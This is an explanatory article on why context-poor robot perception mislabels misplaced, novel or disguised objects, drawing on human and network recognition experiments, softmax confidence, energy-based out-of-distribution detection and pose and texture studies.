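# Context-poor perception in robots, and how decoys and distractions exploit it

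## How does a robot decide what it is looking at?

Robot perception is the part of a robot's software that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, usually a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a speed. Self-driving cars, drones, warehouse arms and air-defence systems all depend on it. A person looking at the same scene also considers what happened a minute ago, what kind of place it is, and what the people there are probably trying to do. *Context-poor perception* labels objects or motion with little or no use of such knowledge. It works when appearance is a good guide to what a thing is and what it will do next, which is most of the time. It can fail when a harmless thing looks dangerous or a dangerous thing looks unremarkable, and some people have reason to cause these mistakes deliberately.

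*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on a Stanford course, describes a robot's work as a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Most modern systems follow some version of this cycle. For example, suppose a wheeled delivery robot sees a cardboard box moving across a goods yard 20 metres ahead and has to decide whether to stop.

### From sensor to action

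The robot's camera is a *passive* sensor. It measures whatever light arrives, so it needs good lighting. Lidar and radar are *active* sensors. A lidar sends out laser pulses, and a radar sends out radio waves. The time *t* that an echo takes to return gives the distance, *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. An echo from a box 20 metres away takes about 133 billionths of a second.

Each sensor captures only part of the scene. The camera records colour and print but does not measure distance directly. The lidar returns a cloud of points that gives shape and distance but not the words on the cardboard box. The radar measures distance, bearing and often speed, but only speed towards or away from the robot, so a box crossing at a right angle gives a speed reading close to zero. None of these sensors detects whether the box is empty.

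The next step is *detection*. For every object it finds, a detector outputs a rectangle around the object, a class from a predefined list, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Classification*, the choice of the label, therefore often happens in the same network as the search for objects. According to the textbook, YOLO, a detector from 2016, took in a colour image of 448 by 448 pixels, or roughly 600,000 numbers, and reduced this to 1,470. These described two candidate rectangles with their confidence values, and one set of probabilities over 20 classes, for each cell of a 7-by-7 grid. Cardboard boxes were not among the 20 classes, and a detector of this kind is a *closed-set classifier*, a model that must assign every input to one of a fixed list of labels.

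The software then usually discards every candidate whose score falls below a chosen threshold, as *MetaDetect* (2020) describes. If a candidate for the cardboard box is kept, it contains only four coordinates, a label that may be wrong, and a score.

*Tracking* links detections over time into one object with a position and a velocity. A simple tracker assumes that velocity stays constant, so that after a time Δ*t* the object should be at *x* + *v*Δ*t*. When new detections come in, the tracker considers only those that lie close enough to the predicted spot. The test is a squared distance scaled by uncertainty,

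*m*² = (*z* − *ẑ*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*z* − *ẑ*),

where *z* is the measured position, *ẑ* the predicted one and *S* the covariance of the difference between them. For a two-dimensional measurement, a limit of about 9.21 should let through 99% of the true matches. If the standard deviation is 20 centimetres in every direction, that limit draws a circle of about 60 centimetres around the prediction. A detection outside the circle cannot update the old track and may start a new one. Trackers also ask for persistence: a common rule confirms a track only after *M* detections in the last *N* frames. When an object disappears from view, the tracker carries it forward on the motion model for a while and then deletes it.

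In the conventional pipeline that *ViP3D* (2022) used as a baseline, the tracker passed only the object's trajectory and a few hand-defined attributes, such as type, size and velocity, to the next stage. In such a pipeline, the next stage has no image of the box or the yard.

*Motion prediction* estimates where the tracked object will go. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software for vehicles, divides the methods into physics-based ones, which rely on handcrafted motion models, and learned ones, which now dominate research. The simplest physics-based model predicts that a box sliding at one metre per second will be three metres further along in three seconds. Physics-based methods need no training and are easy to inspect, but they handle interactions and complicated movement poorly.

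The last step is a rule that chooses an action. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a classical driving system in which a planning module uses forecasts of several seconds to generate a safe trajectory, and a control layer turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The yard robot could use a cruder rule, braking if any object's predicted path comes within a metre of the robot's own path in the next three seconds. Such a rule determines what counts as a *threat*, meaning anything a system treats as needing a protective response, such as braking, an alarm or an engagement (firing on a target). The system's designers set thresholds for how strong the evidence must be before it responds.

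Real systems are more complicated than this chain in two ways. First, the stages run at different speeds. In the textbook's example of a drone, detection runs about 30 times a second, the path planner about 10 times, and the three-dimensional map updates only about twice. Second, most robots carry several sensors and must combine their data into one estimate, a process called *sensor fusion*. A designer can merge raw measurements, intermediate features or finished detections. Merging finished detections needs the least bandwidth, but Gammelli and colleagues warn that it leaves fewer chances to recover evidence a detector missed. For example, if the camera's detector has already discarded the cardboard box, the fusion step cannot recover the image.

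### Four kinds of situational context

*Situational context* is everything beyond an object's own appearance that helps to interpret it. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 265 publications, divides it into three levels. *Prior knowledge* is available before any image arrives (a lion is unlikely in a city street), *local* context comes from the object and its immediate neighbourhood, and *global* context comes from the whole image or a large part of it. *Position* (2024), a paper on explaining vision models, instead uses a scheme based on a 1982 psychological study, which covers which objects appear together, how they are arranged and how large they are. *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) bases a test on similar distinctions, using rendered household scenes in which an object such as a mug hovers in the air, appears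 in an unlikely place or is enlarged to as much as four times its size.

These schemes mostly help a robot recognize what an object is. The robot also has to decide what the object will do and whether it matters, and a division into four kinds is more useful for that.

| Kind of context | For the box in the yard | Stages that could use it | What a simple pipeline receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrounding scene | Flattened boxes by the loading bay, trees bending in the wind | Detection, classification, prediction | The detector gets the image; later stages do not |
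| The recent past | The box fell off a trolley ten seconds ago | Tracking, prediction | A short history of positions and speeds |
| How things normally behave | Empty boxes tumble in a gust and do not steer around puddles | Classification, prediction | Whatever the motion model or the training data happen to contain |
| People's purposes | A worker is pushing the box to a van, or a child is playing inside it | Prediction, choice of action | Nothing |

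A detector can use the scene around an object because the camera image includes it, and Bomatter and colleagues note that neural networks learn which labels go with which surroundings. After detection, information about the scene is lost unless the designer supplies it another way. Road vehicles often use high-definition maps for this, which provide geometric and semantic information about the road.

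The robot stores the recent past only as a track, which can record that the box has moved four metres in four seconds but has no field for the trolley.

A simple system contains even less knowledge of normal behaviour. A constant-velocity model assumes only that objects keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction, whether they are boxes, dogs or forklifts. Designers can choose better-suited models for turning vehicles or for pedestrians who stop and start. Learned predictors can also use road layout and the movements of other road users, which Stratil and colleagues say strongly influence accuracy. A predictor still cannot apply knowledge about cardboard to an object labelled "chair".

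Sensors do not measure purpose. A watchman in the yard infers it from the scene, the last few minutes, his general experience and what he has been told, for instance that the removal firm is coming at four. The simple pipeline has no way to receive such a fact.

### How appearances mislead

Four terms for misleading objects are easy to confuse.

- A *decoy* is an object or signal made to pass for something it is not, so that the system reacts to it. A life-size cardboard policeman in a shop doorway is a decoy for shoplifters.
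- A *disguise* is a change to a real object or person that keeps the system from recognising it. A tarpaulin over a parked motorcycle hides the wheels and handlebars that a detector would need.
- A *distractor* is an object irrelevant to the robot's task that nevertheless changes what the robot does. A bright toy on the kitchen table is a distractor if a robot arm that should fetch a mug reaches for the toy.
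- An *adversarial pattern* is a pattern that someone computes to make a particular kind of model err. It often means nothing to people. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, from 2018, mentions a psychedelically coloured picture of a toaster that researchers placed beside a banana to throw a neural network off.

The terms describe different things about an object (its purpose, its effect or how it was made), so two can apply to the same object. For example, a computed pattern on a jacket that hides the wearer from a detector is also a disguise. A distractor need not be placed with ill intent. In an experiment described in the Quanta article, researchers pasted an elephant into a picture of a living room. The network then labelled a chair as a couch and missed a cup it had previously detected. Such errors occurred even when the elephant was far from the affected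 objects.

The resulting mistakes are either *false positives*, which are alarms with nothing there, or *false negatives*, which are real things missed. The yard robot makes a false positive if it brakes hard for an empty box in the wind, and a false negative if it drives on into a box with a child inside. Decoys are meant to cause false positives, and disguises are meant to cause false negatives. Moving a detection threshold can reduce one kind of error but usually increases the other. If the box gets a score of 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 removes it, while a threshold of 0.3 keeps it along with more shadows and puddles. The tracker's persistence rule involves the same trade-off. Waiting for three detections at 30 frames a second removes many one-frame errors but delays the response to a real object by about a tenth of a second.

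Errors also arise when nobody is trying to deceive the robot. One cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A detector trained on pictures of dry yards in summer may do worse in January, when snow covers the markings and people wear heavy coats. A robot's own actions can also cause this shift. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in driving systems that learn by copying expert drivers. A small error puts the car in a position that experts are seldom in, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover, and the next error is larger.

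### Staged and end-to-end systems

The main argument for a different design is that information is lost at each handover. Guan and colleagues say that a planning module in a staged system may work with abstractions that discard information from the original sensor stream. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) attributes part of the loss to thresholding and filtering between modules, and adds that separately trained modules have misaligned objectives. For example, a detector that scores well on a detection benchmark may not have learned to find what a planner needs.

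An *end-to-end* system learns to map sensor input to an action or a planned path as one problem. Nebot and Berrio Perez treat version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, from 2024, as the turning point for the car industry. In that version, a single neural network replaced the chain of steps between camera input and vehicle controls, along with thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

The counterpart for robot arms is the *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) divides it into three parts. A vision encoder extracts features from the images, a backbone, typically built on a large language model, combines them with the instruction, and a decoder turns the result into control signals. *VLAMotor* (2026) distinguishes monolithic models, in which one network does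 everything, from hierarchical ones, in which a vision-language model splits the task into basic steps and a separate module converts each step into motor commands. Similarly, Guan and colleagues point out that many "end-to-end" driving systems keep internal maps, object representations and safety filters. They count a system as end-to-end if training ties those parts to the final driving task.

An end-to-end yard robot can act without first naming the box. The pixels that show the trolley, the bending trees and a worker's hand on the cardboard can all reach the network that chooses the action, but the network may not use this context. Whether the hand affects the action depends on what the training data rewarded. The written instruction gives the robot its user's purpose, but leaves out what everyone else in the yard is trying to do.

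Nebot and Berrio Perez expect large driving models to generalise better than staged systems because their training covers far more situations. They concede that the imitation stage leaves a model weak on rare cases, which they hope to correct with a second stage that uses reinforcement learning and simulated emergencies. For robot arms, *Embodied-Harness* (2026) reports that end-to-end models typically need large amounts of robot data and remain limited in unseen environments and on variations of a task. A box that behaves oddly in an unfamiliar yard is close to the worst case for either design.

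Errors are harder to trace in an end-to-end system than in a staged one. When a staged robot stops for no good reason, an engineer can check the label, score and predicted path in the log to see which was wrong. Stratil and colleagues note that a fully end-to-end system loses these explicit outputs, which makes it harder to explain and to validate where safety is at stake. They favour a compromise they call *unified perception*, in which one jointly trained module handles at least two of detection, tracking and prediction but still reports objects that a person can check.

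## What does context add to recognition, and do machines use it?

An end-to-end network receives both the pixels of an object and the pixels around it. Under one assumption, we can use probability to calculate exactly how much the surrounding pixels should change the label.

### Context as a prior

Suppose a camera at a bus stop picks up a dark elongated shape in someone's hand, which could be a gun or an umbrella. Bayes' rule combines the look of the shape with what the surroundings make likely:

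P(object | appearance, context) ∝ P(appearance | object) × P(object | context).

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(appearance | object), the *likelihood*, is how often an object of that kind has the observed appearance. P(object | context), the *prior*, is how common the object is in that situation. The complete rule replaces the likelihood with P(appearance | object, context). The shorter form assumes that appearance depends only on what the object is, which is roughly true at best, because context can also change how an object looks. For example, people open their umbrellas in the rain, and dusk hides detail.

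With two candidates, odds are easier to use, because the odds after looking equal the prior odds times the ratio of the two likelihoods. Suppose a gun is four times as likely as an umbrella to produce this shape. This number and those below are invented.

| Situation | Prior odds, gun to umbrella | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the place | 1 to 1 | 4 | 80% |
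| Rainy bus stop | 1 to 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Rainy bus stop, clear close-up | 1 to 10,000 | 100,000 | 91% |
| Shooting range | 100 to 1 | 4 | 99.8% |

Three of the four rows describe the same blurred shape, yet the right answer ranges from almost certainly an umbrella to almost certainly a gun. The prior matters most when appearance is ambiguous, as it is for small, distant or half-hidden objects, and a clear enough view can outweigh it. However, if someone at the bus stop really is holding a gun, a system that correctly applies the prior to a blurred view will miss it. Using context well reduces the total number of mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones will involve unusual cases.

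A classifier already has a prior from its training set. If its designers trained it on as many guns as umbrellas, and its scores match real frequencies in that set, it will give this shape a score of 80% wherever the camera is installed. An engineer who knows the local frequencies can correct this by multiplying the classifier's odds by the local prior odds and dividing by the training odds. But someone has to supply the local odds, and they change when the rain stops and fewer people carry umbrellas.

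### What people gain from the surroundings

Wu, Wu and Kreiman (2018), in *Learning Scene Gist with Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Object Recognition*, measured how much seeing a whole scene helps people recognise an object in it. They picked 1,000 objects at random from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Online workers first saw a box marking where the object would appear, and then the picture for 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time to move the eyes. The picture was either the whole photograph or only the rectangle containing the object, about 150 pixels on a side. Three people labelled each image in each condition, with up to three guesses each, and an image counted as recognised if two of the three people were right.

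People recognised 51.4% of the objects when they were shown alone and 68.5% when they were shown in the full scene. For example, the three people who saw only a cut-out of a toaster called it an appliance, a machine and a sofa, while all three who saw the whole photograph got it right. The gain from context rose roughly with the logarithm of the ratio of surrounding pixels to object pixels, and reached 30% where the surroundings covered about 200 times the object's area.

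In *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019), Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman studied the effect of context in ten experiments with 80 workers each. The objects came in four sizes, from about one to eight degrees of visual angle (one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length). Seeing the full photograph multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but by only 1.1 for the largest. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern if a small object gives weak evidence of what it is.

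People did not need much detail in the surroundings. Neither moderate blurring nor cutting the picture into four pieces and shuffling them measurably reduced recognition, but shuffling 16 or 64 pieces did. A texture with the same low-level statistics as the scene, but nothing recognisable in it, slightly reduced recognition. The surroundings still helped when they appeared alone for 25 milliseconds before the object. A coarse impression of the kind of place and its layout seems to account for much of the benefit.

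The wrong surroundings can make an object harder to recognise. Zhang and colleagues also pasted objects into photographs of scenes where they did not belong, and accuracy fell below the level for the object alone. Bomatter and colleagues then used their rendered household scenes to test several ways an object can be out of place. They generated 15,773 images of 36 kinds of object and showed them for 200 milliseconds to 400 online workers per experiment, about 67,000 trials in all. Lifting an object 25 centimetres off its support lowered accuracy, as did putting it on an unlikely surface (a microwave in a bathroom, for example). Enlarging an object also lowered accuracy, even though bigger objects are normally easier to recognise. Accuracy was lowest for objects that floated halfway up a wall in a room where they are rarely found. People recognised these less often than the same kinds of object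 on a plain background.

*Context-Robust Object Recognition via Object Manipulations in a Synthetic 3D Environment* (Karev, 2021), an undergraduate thesis from the same project, reports an average human accuracy of 71% across all conditions. People were more accurate in normal context than in the other conditions, by an average of 19.5 percentage points for small objects and 10.7 for large ones. Karev expects that people would score almost perfectly with unlimited time, but the project did not test this. The experiments therefore measure how context affects recognition at a first glance, and probably exaggerate how easily it misleads someone who has time to look.

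### Networks on the same pictures

Bomatter and colleagues also ran four networks on the pasted photographs. CATNet, from the 2019 study, and their own CRTNet process the object and its surroundings in separate streams, then combine them. They adapted Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, by giving it the object's location. DenseNet receives only the cropped rectangle, so it serves as a control. The table gives the percentage of objects recognised.

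| | Small object, original photo | Small, alone | Small, wrong scene | Large object, original photo | Large, alone | Large, wrong scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (200 ms) | 56.0 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 88.7 | 77.4 | 59.0 |
| CRTNet | 50.2 | 17.4 | 10.6 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 66.4 |
| CATNet | 37.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 81.8 | 74.8 | 47.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 24.9 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 71.5 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| DenseNet | 13.1 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 63.5 |

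Comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column, because people typed any word they liked after a brief flash, while the networks chose from 55 labels without a time limit. The three networks that receive the surroundings do better with the right scene and worse with the wrong one, as people do. DenseNet's score on small objects barely changes with the scene, and it is the best of all in the wrong scene and the worst in the original photograph. Ignoring context protects a network against misleading surroundings but discards most of the information about a small object. Even DenseNet loses 11 points on large objects in the wrong scene, probably because the corners of the rectangle still contain some background.

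CRTNet attempts to get both benefits. It makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object with its surroundings, and estimates a confidence *p* in the first. Its final answer is

*y* = *p* × *y*(object alone) + (1 − *p*) × *y*(object and context),

so that context counts for less when the object is easy to recognise. This resembles what Bayes' rule does automatically when the likelihood ratio is large.

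On the rendered household scenes, CRTNet's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with human scores across 12 conditions, compared with 0.73 for Faster R-CNN and 0.36 for CATNet. Bomatter and colleagues take this as a sign of human-like context use, but a version of CRTNet that relied on the object alone also reached 0.89, so the correlation is weak evidence for that claim. CRTNet, which was trained on ordinary photographs, also scored below people on these images, particularly for small objects.

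### Guessing the object from the background

Removing the object from an image tests more directly what a network has learned from the surroundings. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) blacked out every labelled object in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a network on what was left. They then gave volunteers the same task, merging the 1,000 original categories into 127 that people could remember. The network named the missing object correctly in 41.65% of cases and the volunteers in 18.36%. When shown the object with little or no background, people were correct in 81.25% of cases and the network in 75.32%.

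Part of the network's lead comes from practice, because it had trained on about 289,000 pictures with black rectangles in them and the volunteers had not. A network trained on ordinary, complete photographs did much worse on backgrounds alone. It named 3.83% of the missing objects over the original 1,000 categories, compared with 14.41% for the network trained on backgrounds and 0.1% for random guessing. Photographs therefore contain far more information about missing objects than people use, and normal training picks up some of it.

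Stronger networks pick up more from context. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, covered the labelled object with a white patch in 31,801 ImageNet pictures and tested 32 networks that had trained on complete photographs. ResNet-18, their baseline, was right on 74.3% of the unaltered pictures and 0.89% of the backgrounds. The strongest network they list was right on 87.4% and 5.88%. Some of the correct answers on backgrounds may be due to careless labelling, since a picture of ants can still show a few ants after the patch is added, but that should affect all the networks to some extent.

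When Sehwag and colleagues replaced the background with plain white or a texture, the same networks all lost accuracy, but the stronger ones lost less. On VOC12, a smaller dataset, accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on white and to 46% on textures. Better networks seem to extract more from every part of the picture, so a high score on background-only images does not by itself mean that a network neglects the object.

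In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training data but has little to do with what makes the object what it is. For example, a network might label cows partly by the grass under them. Standard training encourages this because it rewards the right label regardless of which pixels led to it. Sehwag and colleagues propose a training objective that penalises dependence on the background. But the grass is also legitimate evidence, as the experiments with people show. It becomes a shortcut when the network gives it more weight than is warranted where the robot works.

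### Too much background, too little situation

Networks can therefore use the background of an image to name an object that nobody can see, while the yard robot of the previous section cannot work out why a box is in its path. Both can be true because "context" means the background in the first case and the situation in the second. Labelled photographs contain many backgrounds, but little information about the time of day or whether a family is moving house.

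Most photographs of streets show cars, benches and bicycles but no sofas, so when a sofa is on a pavement, the background makes the label "bench" more likely and "sofa" less likely. A passer-by who sees an open removal van immediately expects sofas there for the next hour. A network can make the same adjustment only if its training happened to link removal vans with furniture.

The network's prior, the term P(object | context) in Bayes' rule, has two faults. The network learned it from photographs that differ from the place where it works, and the prior leaves out facts that would have corrected it. Neither fault shows as long as objects stay where they usually are. When an object is out of place, the background favours a wrong label and nothing else in the system counteracts it.

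The elephant-in-the-living-room experiment mentioned earlier tests a harder case, because the odd object can also change the labels of things around it. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut objects out of MS-COCO photographs and pasted them into others, moving each object across the picture in small steps. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one.

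To measure how often a pasted object affected the detection of other objects, they compared the boxes around the original objects in 29 images before and after pasting. They scored the match between boxes, with 1 being a perfect match, and first counted any score below 0.5 as a disturbance, which they describe as a loose criterion. The pasted object disturbed the original detections in 20.6% of all positions, and in 4.5% of the positions where it covered none of the originally detected objects. With a stricter threshold of 0.95, the figures were 53.7% and 9%. Most of the disturbance therefore came from one object covering another, an old problem for detectors. Effects on objects it didn't cover are real but much less frequent, and 29 images are a small sample.

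Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes, only some of which really involve context. One is distribution shift, since cutting and pasting leaves abrupt edges that are rare in natural photographs. Another is how detectors filter their output. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes and keeps the one with the highest score. If the pasted elephant hides the object in that box, a lower-scoring box with another label may survive, which can then affect other boxes that overlap it.

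They also demonstrate an effect they call feature interference. The detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". When they blacked out everything outside the rectangle around the cat, the label stayed the same. When they also blacked out the background inside the rectangle, the label changed to "cat", and when they then filled the area outside with random noise, it changed to "dog". The cat's pixels were the same throughout. Such detectors compute each label from features that cover a wide area, so unrelated pixels mix with those of the object.

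Some of their examples do look like ordinary context applied to the wrong case. A small, dark, oblong object near a television is usually a remote control, and when they copied a cow within its own photograph so that its foot was near a television, the detector labelled the foot "remote".

### Vision-language models on misplaced objects

A *vision-language model* takes an image and a written question and answers in words. These models are trained on far more varied material than the older detectors, and may have learned from text that people put sofas on pavements when they move house. Tests from 2025 show that misplaced objects still cause errors. They do not settle whether the gap between models and people has narrowed, because two of the more detailed tests report their main results only for models.

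In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) began with 50 yes-or-no questions about objects that fit the scene, such as whether a picture of a baseball field contains a baseball bat. They then kept each picture and its correct answer but asked about a different object, either one that was present but did not fit, such as a vehicle by the field, or one that was absent but would have fitted. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Four models, including GPT-5, scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions and between 58 and 61 on the altered ones. Random guessing would score about 50, because half the correct answers were "yes".

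Li and colleagues go too far in attributing this fall entirely to context. The pictures were identical but the objects differed, and a vehicle at the edge of a sports field may simply be harder to see than a bat. Their larger benchmark of 2,000 questions gives a better estimate. To find objects that were present but unexpected, they gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger things in a photograph and asked whether a smaller object would be there. To find objects that were absent but plausible, they used a network that scores how well words match a picture. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.6, and GPT-5 scored 78.6. GPT-5 missed about 29% of the objects that were present and answered "yes" for roughly one in eight that were absent.

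They also compared objects of similar size across benchmarks. GPT-5 found 94.3% of large objects in an older benchmark with ordinary questions and 84.3% in theirs. The figures were 88.5% and 71.7% for medium objects, and 78.2% and 67.9% for small ones. Unexpectedness appears to lower this model's score by 10 to 17 points, which is a substantial loss but smaller than the test with 50 questions suggests.

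Li and colleagues explain the errors in terms close to Bayes' rule. When the evidence from the object's own region is weak, the expectation from the scene dominates, so the model answers "no" when a train is present in an office, or "yes" when the ball is missing from a baseball field. They add that scoring answers only as right or wrong during training rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty. Training Qwen3-VL-8B further on 600 such questions raised its score from 79.6 to 82.8. Most of the improvement was on absent objects, and the model still missed about a quarter of the objects that were present.

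Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, tested the role of the scene by obscuring it. They used an image generator to replace one object in each of about 1,900 photographs with others that fitted the scene to a high, medium or low degree, and asked six models to name the object in a marked region. Accuracy was about 80% for original objects and about 40% for replacements that fitted moderately or badly. It was also about 80% when the generator replaced an object with another of the same kind, such as a laptop with another laptop, which rules out the editing itself as the cause. But accuracy was only about 50% for replacements that fitted the scene well, so much of the loss came from something other than poor fit. The new objects may have been less familiar to the models.

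Covering parts of the picture with visual noise separated these influences better. When the object did not belong in the scene, accuracy rose steadily as the noise hid more of the surroundings. When moderate noise covered the object instead, the models still named about half of the original objects correctly, but almost none of the out-of-place replacements. They were evidently guessing from the scene, which is a good strategy unless the object is out of place.

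None of this gives a human score to compare with the models'. People who checked 300 of the ORIC questions found errors in only 2%, so someone with time to look could presumably answer nearly all of them. Models from 2025 fall well short of that. By 2021, though, CRTNet had already outperformed people who saw a picture for only a fifth of a second, in 15 of the 16 conditions with pasted photographs. Merlo and colleagues cite a direct comparison between people and current types of model, by Junker and Zarrieß in 2025, in which the surrounding scene influenced the models' descriptions of ambiguous tangram shapes less than it influenced people's.

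An object's position may matter as much to a robot as what the object is. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes tests of Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in a written prompt. The researchers inserted artificial objects at random places on photographed roads. When they kept the kind of object ("robot") and the prompt ("object on the street") the same, the misses clustered in particular parts of the scene, so the detector could overlook an object in one place on a road and find it elsewhere on the same road.

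## Why does a novel object get a confident wrong label?

Most of the objects in the previous section's tests were on the model's list of labels, even when they were in the wrong place. Robots also meet objects that are not on the list. A closed-set classifier whose only labels are "person", "car" and "dog" has to give a kangaroo one of those three. Its confidence score is often low in such cases, but the standard formula can also produce a very high score when the evidence for every label is weak.

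### Confidence without evidence

For each label on its list, a classifier computes a raw score, called a *logit*, which can be any positive or negative number. A higher score means stronger evidence for that label. The *softmax* function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

Here *s*ₖ is the score for label *k*, and the sum runs over every label on the list. The listed labels share all the probability, so none is left for "something else".

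Suppose a pedestrian gets scores of 4 for "person", 1 for "car" and 0 for "dog". The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so "person" gets 54.6/58.3, or 94%. Then suppose an object that resembles none of the three gets −6, −9 and −10. Every score is 10 lower, which shrinks each exponential by a factor of about 22,000. The factor cancels in the division, and "person" gets 94% again. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so the percentage doesn't reflect how low they all were.

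The logarithm of the sum in the denominator keeps the information that the division discards:

*L* = log Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

This *log-sum-exp*, *L*, is about 4.1 for the pedestrian and −5.9 for the unknown object. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) used it to flag inputs that are unlike the training data, instead of trusting the labels given to them. They call −*L* the *energy* of an input and flag the input if its energy is above a threshold. They also showed that the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the highest score minus *L*. That is 4 − 4.066 = −0.066 for the pedestrian and −6 + 5.934 = −0.066 for the unknown object. Subtracting *L* removes the difference in overall score level between the two, so softmax gives both the same confidence.

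In one example from Liu and colleagues, a network that had learned ten kinds of animals and vehicles received a photograph of a house number. Its softmax confidence was 0.99, compared with 1.0 for a picture of a familiar kind. The values of *L* were further apart, at 7.11 and 11.19. Liu and colleagues then tested six collections of unfamiliar images, setting each threshold so that 95% of the familiar images passed. On average, 51% of the unfamiliar images also passed when the test used softmax confidence, compared with 33% when it used energy. The energy figure ranged from 8% on a collection of scenes to 53% on textures.

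Energy cannot detect a kangaroo that looks enough like a dog to score 4 for that label, because *L* is then high too. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar images, but the standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same number to every score changes *L* but not the loss, so ordinary training does not guarantee that familiar images get a higher *L*, though they usually do.

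Engineers can create the gap deliberately by training the model further on a large set of unrelated images. After this training, filtering by energy let through 3.3% of the unfamiliar test images, compared with 8.5% for an older method that used the same extra images. The settings may not carry over to another task. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which applies the method to photographs of plant diseases, had to derive new energy limits from its own data.

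A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images rejects the other 5%. A robot that sees ten familiar objects in every frame, at 30 frames a second, would get about 15 false "unknown" flags per second. The tracker can filter out brief flags, but the robot then responds more slowly to real unknowns.

### Unfamiliar poses and surfaces

An object can be novel because its category is missing from the list, or because it is a known object in an unfamiliar pose or with an unfamiliar surface. If the category is missing, the right output is "none of these". But an overturned school bus or a teapot with a zebra pattern has a correct label, and a system that only flags it as strange loses useful information.

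In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how much an object's pose affected the accuracy of Inception-v3, a leading image classifier of its day. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain background so that the classifier could not use the scene as a clue. It labelled 83% of ordinary upright views correctly. When the researchers chose rotations and positions at random, it labelled only 3.09% of the median object's images correctly.

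The 97% failure rate is for objects in random poses, which included every orientation and a wide range of distances. The correct answers clustered where the object was close to the camera, so some of the errors came from objects that were small in the picture. Gizmodo wrongly reported the figure as the failure rate when objects moved slightly. Alcorn and colleagues tested slight movements separately, starting from correctly labelled poses and changing one angle at a time. The smallest change that produced an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees, though many larger changes produced none.

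Most of the wrong labels had low confidence. The median probability was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for correct ones, so a confidence threshold would remove many errors. But errors with a probability of at least 0.7 still occurred throughout the range of poses, and they included 797 different wrong labels across the 30 objects. Anh Nguyen, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo that a small rotation could get a fire truck labelled a school bus with near certainty. He expected the same problem in warehouse robots and in home robots that look for keys, because the objects they pick up can lie at any angle.

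The researchers also found that AlexNet, an older classifier, misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently got wrong. This is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it sounds, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.7% of random poses. The two classifiers gave the same wrong label in only 10.1% of AlexNet's errors.

Training AlexNet on rendered poses of 30 objects cut its error on those objects from 99.7% to 6.7%, but its error on seven new objects fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what those 30 objects look like from every side but little about rotation in general, possibly because 30 objects are too few.

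Changing an object's surface can be just as damaging. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2022) covered computer models of eight everyday objects with seven animal skins, from crocodile to zebra. They tested ResNet-18, a small classifier, on images it had labelled correctly when the objects had their original surfaces. Its accuracy fell by 90 to 95%, and its labels usually fitted the skin better than the shape. Someone might exploit this weakness by painting stripes on a military truck. For a mug seen from one fixed angle, the label even changed with the mixture of water, milk and coffee inside.

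### ObjectNet, then and now

Computer models of objects lack some of the detail of real ones. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, therefore asked people to photograph things in their own homes. A phone app told each worker which of four kinds of room to use, which of 50 rotations to give the object and which of three viewpoints to photograph it from. Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures of 313 kinds of object, and the researchers kept 50,000. Boris Katz, one of the researchers, explained the aim in Axios' *An obstacle course to make AI better* by saying that a robot should not mistake an upside-down chair on the floor for a backpack.

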